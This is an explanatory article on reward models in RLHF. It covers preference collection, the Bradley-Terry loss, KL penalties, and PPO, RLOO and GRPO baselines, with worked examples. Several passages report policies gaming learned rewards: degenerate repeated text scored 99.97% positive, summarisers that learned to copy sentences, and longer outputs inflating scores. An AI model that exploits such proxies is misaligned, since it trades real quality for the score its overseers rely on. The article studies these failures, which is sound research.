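# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how preferences became an optimisation target

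## What is a reward model, and why is one needed?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to track how much people would prefer that response. It is the central component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. Developers ask people which of two or more responses is better, fit a reward model to their answers, and then train the language model to write responses that score higher. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT's release. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as the root of modern post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on raw text.

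Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). It produces a full response by sampling a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses, $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a given situation. A language model is therefore a policy in which the situation is the prompt and the action is the response.

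After the first phase of training, a language model continues text the way web pages do. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model that has had no post-training. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. The output contains the right answer, but training to imitate web text doesn't favour stopping after it.

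Reinforcement learning is one way to change such habits through trial and error. A program tries something and receives a number as a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a request for advice comes with no score.

### Why the number has to be learned

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) illustrates what OpenAI's customers were asking for with requests such as five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, or a short story in which a bear befriends a seal. Nobody knows how to write a formula for the quality of answers to the first request, since it would have to separate practical advice from platitude using only the words on the page.

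For summaries, the usual rough substitute for human judgement is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared summaries optimised for ROUGE with summaries optimised for a learned reward model, and people preferred those optimised for the reward model. The same problem arises in robotics. A robot learning to scramble an egg needs a reward computed from its sensor readings, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that increases the reward without satisfying the person who designed it.

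Another option is to show the machine what to do and have it imitate. This can work, but some behaviours are hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Stiennon and colleagues explain that even when demonstrations are plentiful, training a model to raise the probability of human-written text gives no extra weight to serious errors. Inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym both count only as departures from the text. The model also learns to reproduce the poor demonstrations along with the good ones.

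Judging a behaviour is easier than performing or programming it. Someone who cannot do a backflip, or program one, can still tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expect human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. These judgements can be unreliable, however, and the study's own crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

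A reward model is needed because training requires scores for far more responses than people can practically judge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had at most 60,000 human labels for a task, while their training runs scored two million responses. A reward model learns from the limited set of human judgements and then scores new responses, most of which no person will ever read.

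### One prompt through the three stages

The standard recipe has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues give a short example that lets us follow one prompt through all three. The prompt is a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day, is nervous and would like tips. He and his date will cycle for half an hour to the beach, but the weather is too poor for swimming. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

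**Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers continue training a pretrained language model on examples of the desired behaviour, here Reddit posts paired with the summaries their writers added. These examples vary in quality. The young man's own summary leaves out the cycling and describes a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which garbles what he wrote in the post. After this stage, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) produces a serviceable summary. It includes the date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring and do, but omits that this is his first date, which is why he is asking.

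To train the reward model, the developers sample several summaries of each post and show them in pairs to hired labelers, who pick the better one. For example, a labeler might prefer a summary of the beach post that mentions the first date to one that leaves it out. The post, the two summaries and the choice together make one item of preference data. The reward model begins as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that returns a single number, the score. Training pushes the score of the chosen summary above the score of the rejected one. It relies on a statistical assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of the choice to the gap between the scores. After training on tens of thousands of these choices, the reward model can score a summary that nobody has judged.

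**Optimisation.** The policy starts as another copy of the supervised model. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy's probabilities towards whatever scored well. This repeats over many posts without human involvement. After training, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary of the beach post mentions the first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips and the nerves. It is also the longest of the three summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the gap between their feedback-trained and supervised models of this size.

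To keep the trained policy from drifting too far in the last stage, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the supervised model. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, they draw many responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. At 10 nats, the value that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one task, a typical response is about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy.

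The same researchers also trained a policy without any penalty to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The policy ended up writing "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after quite different passages, and the classifier rated this output 99.97% positive.

### From simulated robots to assistants

Researchers had learned rewards from human ratings and rankings before 2017, but on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where the policy and the reward model are both large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven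 Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agent matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The experiments with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. The most persuasive case was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, a task with no true reward to compare with, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves supplied in under an hour.

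They also found that the timing of the feedback mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so volleys went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early play and needed new comparisons during training to learn the rest.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the robot with a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and the video clips with text. Labelers chose the best of four continuations or summaries, which let them compare more options for each prompt they read. The method needed little data to change the style of continuations. After 5,000 choices, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description.

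Summarisation went less well. Policies trained with 60,000 labels became what the researchers called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones in 96% of cases. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, training raised the score, but the score measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

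Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with that of the earlier study, changed the labelling more than the algorithm. They gathered comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team used 64,832 comparisons to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Longer summaries account for some of the gains, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the references about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

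This earlier work concerned one narrow task at a time. With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's text interface. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings of four to nine responses each, and 31,000 with no human labels for the final stage. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. The comparison with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of the reward model, because InstructGPT was also trained on the demonstrations, but comparisons between the intermediate stages help separate the two effects. Supervised fine-tuning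 beat GPT-3 with a good prompt, and training against the reward model beat supervised fine-tuning.

A month later, in April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar assistant built around conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations they picked the more helpful reply, and in another, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which suggests that the first of the three stages is more a convenience than a necessity. For about five weeks they also retrained the reward model (which they called the preference model) and the policy roughly weekly, and had crowdworkers chat with each new policy to collect harder comparisons. The Pong agent had already shown the need to keep updating the reward model as the policy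 changes, and here the updates were slower and more manageable.

### Where reward models stand in 2026

RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Lambert places it beside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check such as a test suite or a known answer provides the reward, so no model of human preferences is needed. *MInTRL* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as a central approach for mathematics and code, with extensions to models that use tools over many steps. The stages also no longer run in a single sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternates supervised training with reinforcement learning, using each twice.

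Learned reward models are still used for tasks whose answers cannot be checked directly, but they are no longer the only method. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a shift towards scoring open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model marks one by one.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent training recipe from Amazon, combines a learned reward model with other training signals. The team trained an open model in eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and then using verifiable rewards for reasoning and coding. Instruction following and web search relied on language-model judges. RLHF came last because the team reasoned that a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit, so the policy should spend the least time training on it. Instead of hiring labelers, the team used an openly available reward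 model with 8 billion parameters for scores, and took the 75,815 prompts from the conversations that Anthropic had released in 2022.

The last stage improved the model in the areas the team had targeted. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that measures win rates on open-ended requests, the model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. This is one recipe, and Chang and colleagues complain that few developers publish theirs in usable detail, so it is weak evidence about practice at the largest laboratories. When the team tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward model's scores became unreliable, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. The team also left out prompts that involved tools or intricate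 constraints, because the reward model could not detect whether a response had met them.

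## How do human comparisons become a score?

Preference data contain choices but no scores, because nobody knows what score a response should get. Developers assume a statistical relation between scores and choices, then search for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. What a score means therefore depends on how people made the choices and how well the assumed relation describes them.

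### Collecting the comparisons

The simplest way to collect preference data is to ask people which of two responses is better, but researchers can also ask how much better it is. In Bai and colleagues' chats, crowdworkers chose a reply by pressing one of eight buttons, ranging from a strong preference for reply A to a strong preference for reply B. An even number of buttons leaves no neutral middle, so crowdworkers had to favour one reply. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, contrasts this scale with the five-point scale on the public leaderboard LMArena, where the middle option is a tie.

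The middle of the eight-point scale served roughly as a tie option. The team told crowdworkers to press a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or equally bad, especially if both had serious problems, and threw out every comparison marked with the weakest preference. It gave the rest equal weight, recording which reply was chosen and which was rejected but not how strong the preference was. In the later rounds, some workers could also edit a reply, and the team stored the edited version as chosen over the original.

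Reward models usually train on pairs of responses, even when labelers see more than two at once. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted more comparisons from each prompt. A labeler first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all four to nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, but the team dropped the tied pairs before training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes an earlier shift from asking people to pick the best of four responses to asking them to compare two.

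Labelers can instead rate each response separately, but those ratings depend on each labeler's personal standard. If a strict labeler gives two responses 2 and 3 while a lenient one gives them 4 and 5, their ratings differ even though both prefer the second response. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep any ratings as extra information. Ratings can also be converted into pairs, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, which pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Some pairs need no judge. For a mathematics problem, a correct solution can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

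Labelers follow written instructions on what "better" means, and these instructions differ between teams. While producing training data, InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the reward model learned a different order of priorities from the one used in evaluation. For borderline cases in those evaluations, labelers were told to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers judge "helpful" and "harmful" by intuition, though they did say that lying isn't helpful. Labelers with the same instructions still disagree on many pairs, and some of their tendencies, such as preferring longer responses, carry over into the scores.

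The response a labeler chooses may still be bad. When both responses to a question are wrong, the labeler picks the less bad one, and the record looks the same as it would if both were excellent.

### From choices to a loss

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a strength, a positive number $p$, and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

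$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can more easily output a number of any size and sign, so researchers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and let the network produce $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

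where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The strengths have dropped out, and only the gap between the two scores remains. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers $i$.

Now let $r_\theta(x, y)$ be the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. For any comparison in the data, the formula gives the probability that the labeler would make the choice on record. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. Maximum likelihood means picking the $\theta$ that makes this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

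$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right).$$

In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) average the right-hand form over their training data. Ouyang and colleagues give the left-hand form, which is equal to it. Swapping the two scores inside the exponential would make training raise the scores of the responses that people rejected.

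Suppose a labeler compared the two summaries of the Reddit post about a first date and chose the one that mentions the date. If the reward model currently gives that summary 1.2 and the other 0.2, the gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is one minus the predicted probability, or 0.269. The table gives the same quantities for other gaps.

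| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The loss gradient with respect to the score gap is almost fifty times as large for pairs the reward model gets badly wrong as for pairs it already ranks correctly by a gap of 4. The gradient never reaches zero, though. If a reward model could fit every recorded choice, the loss would keep falling as the gaps grew without limit, which is one reason long training on a fixed dataset can go wrong.

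Because each response gets a single score, the score differences for two pairs can determine the prediction for a third. If summary A scores 1 above summary B, and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C and the formula predicts that people choose A over C 88% of the time. People's actual choices may not fit this pattern. If most labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and training can only produce scores that fit them approximately.

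### The network that produces the score

At every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. Its ordinary last layer converts this list into one number for each token in the vocabulary. The output layer that replaces it in a reward model computes only the score, in the common version as

$$r_\theta(x, y) = w \cdot h + b,$$

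where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant.

The network takes the prompt and response together as input and uses the hidden state at the final token, often an end-of-text marker. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. Training adjusts the rest of the network along with the new layer. This lets the reward model use what the language model learned about grammar, facts and style from far more text than any set of comparisons contains.

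InstructGPT's developers used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size. A version with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable and it would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size. InstructGPT's developers got similar results whether they started the reward model from plain GPT-3, the supervised model or a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks. Malik and colleagues, who trained many reward models from more recent language models, found that the starting model does matter, even among models of the same family.

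Researchers also disagree about how long to train. InstructGPT's reward model quickly got worse on held-out comparisons when it was trained on the data more than once, and a single pass became standard practice. Malik and colleagues, however, found that more than one pass can help.

### Using rankings, ties and degrees of preference

Splitting rankings into pairs creates a statistical problem. The 36 pairs from a nine-response ranking all come from one person reading one prompt, so they are far from independent, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses:

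$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\right)\right].$$

Here $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. The averaging keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The network also saves computation by scoring each of the nine responses once and reusing the scores in all 36 comparisons.

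The Plackett-Luce model handles a ranking without splitting it. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: the labeler picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

If three responses have scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the probability of picking the highest-scoring one first is 0.665. The probability of then picking the middle one over the last is 0.731, so the full ranking has probability 0.486. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With four responses and only the first choice recorded, it gives the loss that Ziegler and colleagues used when they asked people to pick the best of four. Lambert mentions the Starling chat models as a prominent example of training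 on full rankings.

Neither approach uses the strength of a preference. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, tried to include it by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

In Lambert's example, a labeler gives the chosen response 5 points out of 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. For the two summaries with scores 1.2 and 0.2, subtracting that margin would reduce the gap from 1 to an effective −2. The loss would rise from 0.313 to 2.127 and the gradient weight from 0.269 to 0.881, so training would keep pushing the scores apart long after they were in the right order. With the margin, however, a score gap no longer represents the odds of a choice. Meta's team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as they scaled up. Lambert finds no single best practice among the published modifications.

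Developers also tend to drop ties, although ties carry information. They could instead count a tie as half a win for each response, which would make the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. If they drop the tie, the difference between the scores depends on what the network infers from other pairs. Malik and colleagues test for the resulting fault with questions that have many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that strongly prefers "green" to "red" would train the policy to favour green, even though no labeler meant to express that preference.

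### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to both scores in the worked example gives 6.2 and 5.2. The gap is still 1, so the probability, the loss and the gradient are unchanged. The constant $b$ in the last layer is also added to both scores, so it cancels out of every comparison, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero.

The constant added to the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to another without contradicting any of their choices. If a reward model gives a dull poem 4 and an elegant proof 1, the difference reflects only how the network happened to generalise, because no labeler compared the two.

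Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by one constant so that the responses their labelers had written averaged zero. This fixes the overall level but leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. Those offsets don't affect which response to a given prompt scores best, but they matter when comparing scores across prompts, for example by keeping every response above a fixed threshold. When Bai and colleagues looked for gender bias, they regarded individual scores as not directly meaningful, so they compared the score differences between sentences that varied in a single gendered word.

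In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions cannot be told apart using various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, because they would produce identical data. They consider sequences of steps, each with its own reward, and value a sequence by adding up its rewards, with later ones discounted. A response fits this description if each token is treated as a step.

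For comparisons between complete sequences, with choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, two kinds of freedom remain. Rewards for steps that can never occur are arbitrary, which is harmless while the environment stays the same. The other freedom is called potential shaping. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with the same value at every starting state, and replace the reward $R$ for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

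$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Along any sequence, what one step adds the next step takes away, so the total changes only by the value at the start. Every comparison between complete sequences comes out as before.

For a language model, this means that comparisons of whole responses can't show which part of a response earned the score. A reward that gives all the credit for a good answer to its opening sentence fits the same choices as well as one that gives it all to the last sentence. Standard reward models give one score at the end, so they don't have to divide the credit. RLHF also leaves the reward less determined than this theorem does, because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between sequences with different starting points. Their comparisons leave a single unknown constant, while comparisons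 within prompts leave one for each prompt.

### Where the scale comes from

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the size of the gaps between scores but leaves their offsets open. A labeler who picks A over B doesn't say how much better A is, so the size of the gap comes from how consistently people choose A. If they choose A over B 73% of the time, the gap is 1; if they choose it 88% of the time, the gap is 2. When each pair has only one label, the reward model has to infer these rates from similar pairs.

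Perfectly consistent labelers would be less informative than ones who sometimes waver. Suppose people always choose A over B and B over C. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1, because only the order counts. But the choice of scores can change which policy is best. Compare a policy that always gives response B with one that gives A half the time and C half the time. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, both average 2. With 100, 2 and 1, the mixed policy averages 50.5, while the first still averages 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, noiseless comparisons reveal only an ordering, which is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random. Choices between gambles would also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but labelers in the standard procedure never see gambles.

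A Bradley-Terry score measures the gap between two answers by how consistently people prefer one to the other, so it cannot distinguish a difference that is easy to see from one that is large. Suppose two answers are identical except for a typing error in one, and 95% of people choose the clean version. The gap is $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$. If 60% of people prefer one piece of advice about whether to leave a job to another, the gap is 0.4. On the reward model's scale, the typing error is about seven times as important as the difference in advice. Few people would consider it that important, but they agree about it because it is easy to see.

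The scale also merges two sources of inconsistency. One person may waver between two responses, or two people may hold firm but opposite views. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same score gap and all labelers chose independently with the same odds, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6, with each labeler picking the favoured response 84% of the time. Labelers who never waver but want different things could produce the same agreement rate, and the fitted scores would look similar.

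All this relies on people making errors as the model assumes, less often as the gap between two scores widens. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise carry no information about the size of the gap, and that real human choices are unlikely to match the assumption perfectly. Suppose labelers know that A is better than B and B is better than C, but press the wrong button 10% of the time whatever the pair. They then choose the better response 90% of the time in all three pairs. Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce this, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two gaps. The best fit puts a gap of about 1.6 between A and B and between B and C, which predicts 84% for those pairs and 96% for A against C. The scores still rank the three responses correctly, but the sizes of the gaps are a product of the formula.

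Bai and colleagues checked how far real choices depart from the curve. They grouped held-out pairs by score gap and counted how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring reply. The results followed the logistic curve very closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, people's choices were slightly more predictable than the scores implied. Elo chess ratings use the same curve in different units, with a score gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. The team could therefore compare reward model scores directly with crowdworkers' preferences between models.

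This is good evidence that score gaps predict choice rates on average, for replies like those in the training data. But some kinds of reply can still score too high and others too low, with the errors cancelling out in the average. The check also covers only the range of scores that ordinary replies receive, and the team found serious failures once reinforcement learning pushed the scores much higher.

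## How does the score steer the language model's training?

With a reward model that can score any response, developers could simply train the policy to raise its average score. They hold it back, because the scores are most trustworthy on responses like the ones people compared. For a prompt $x$, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

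averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ writes, and the second is the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$, which developers choose before training, is the price of each nat of movement in score points. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has moved 10 nats must have raised its average score by more than 1 point to beat the reference policy on this objective.

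*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a higher score will bring higher true quality and that the penalty will help preserve what the model learned in earlier training. Whether the penalty prevents harm is an empirical question.

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so developers can apply the penalty to each response separately. The reward for a response is then its score minus $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. For example, if a summary scores 2.0 and the current policy is 148 times as likely to write it as the reference policy, the logarithm is about 5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reward is about 1.5.

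### One score per response

In most reinforcement learning problems, a program acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. RLHF is simpler because, as Lambert describes it, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the episode then ends. The next prompt doesn't depend on what the policy just wrote, and there are no later rewards to discount. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't affect the next.

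This bandit has too many arms to try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{225}$ possible summaries of 48 tokens. The policy has to generalise from the few thousand responses it samples in each round of training. It can do this because all responses depend on the same network parameters.

The policy writes each summary token by token, but the whole summary counts as one action and receives one score, which doesn't show how much each token contributed. The simplest algorithms give every token equal credit and rely on averaging. Over many summaries, they raise the probability of wording that tends to appear in high-scoring ones more often than they lower it.

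### One update, step by step

The algorithms that do this are called policy gradient methods. Leave the KL penalty aside for a moment. The average score on a prompt is the sum over all responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. Its gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the average fastest, is

$$\sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

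The two sides are equal because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so an algorithm can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled response, the algorithm finds the parameter change that would make the response more likely and multiplies that change by the score. It uses only the reward model's score, not the model's internal workings, so it also works when the score comes from a test suite.

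Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post and the reward model scores them 6, 3, 2 and 1. All four scores are positive, so the formula as it stands would push up the probability of every summary, including the worst. Probabilities must sum to one, so each push also lowers the probability of other summaries, and with enough samples the best summaries would become more likely overall. With only four, much of the change in probabilities depends on which summaries the policy happened to write.

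Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every score reduces this noise. The difference between score and baseline is the advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

for any $b$ that doesn't depend on the response. With a baseline of 3, the four advantages are 3, 0, −1 and −2. The algorithm now makes the best summary more likely, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less likely. Then the policy writes new summaries and the cycle starts again.

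If the reward model gives all four summaries nearly the same score, the advantages are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. This is why Razin and colleagues argue that a reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be ineffective for training.

### Where PPO, RLOO and GRPO get the baseline

PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, learns its baseline. A second copy of the language model, called the value function, takes the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. It is trained alongside the policy, on the same responses. Because it makes a prediction at every token, PPO can give each token its own advantage. If the predicted score jumps when a summary mentions the first date, the words that mention it get most of the credit. But developers have to hold another large model in memory and train it well, and Lambert notes that research has not established best practices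 for training it.

PPO also limits how much the policy can change on one batch of responses. Developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps per batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it. For a token with advantage $A$, it maximises

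$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where the clip function holds the ratio inside a narrow band. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from this batch once its probability has risen by 20%. The clip restrains movement within a batch, whereas the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference policy.

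RLOO and GRPO sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores, so they don't need a value function. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, subtracts the average score of the whole group, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also keeps PPO's clip. Both algorithms give every token of a response the same advantage.

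| Score of the summary | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage before division | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −1.00 | −0.46 |
| 1 | −2.67 | −2.00 | −0.93 |

GRPO's average includes the score of the response being judged, so its baseline breaks the rule that $b$ must not depend on the response. This does little harm in practice. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that, before the division, GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by $(K-1)/K$ for a group of $K$ responses. In the table the factor is three quarters, so the step is slightly smaller but in the same direction. *What Broke & Why* tells practitioners who switch to RLOO to expect something "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

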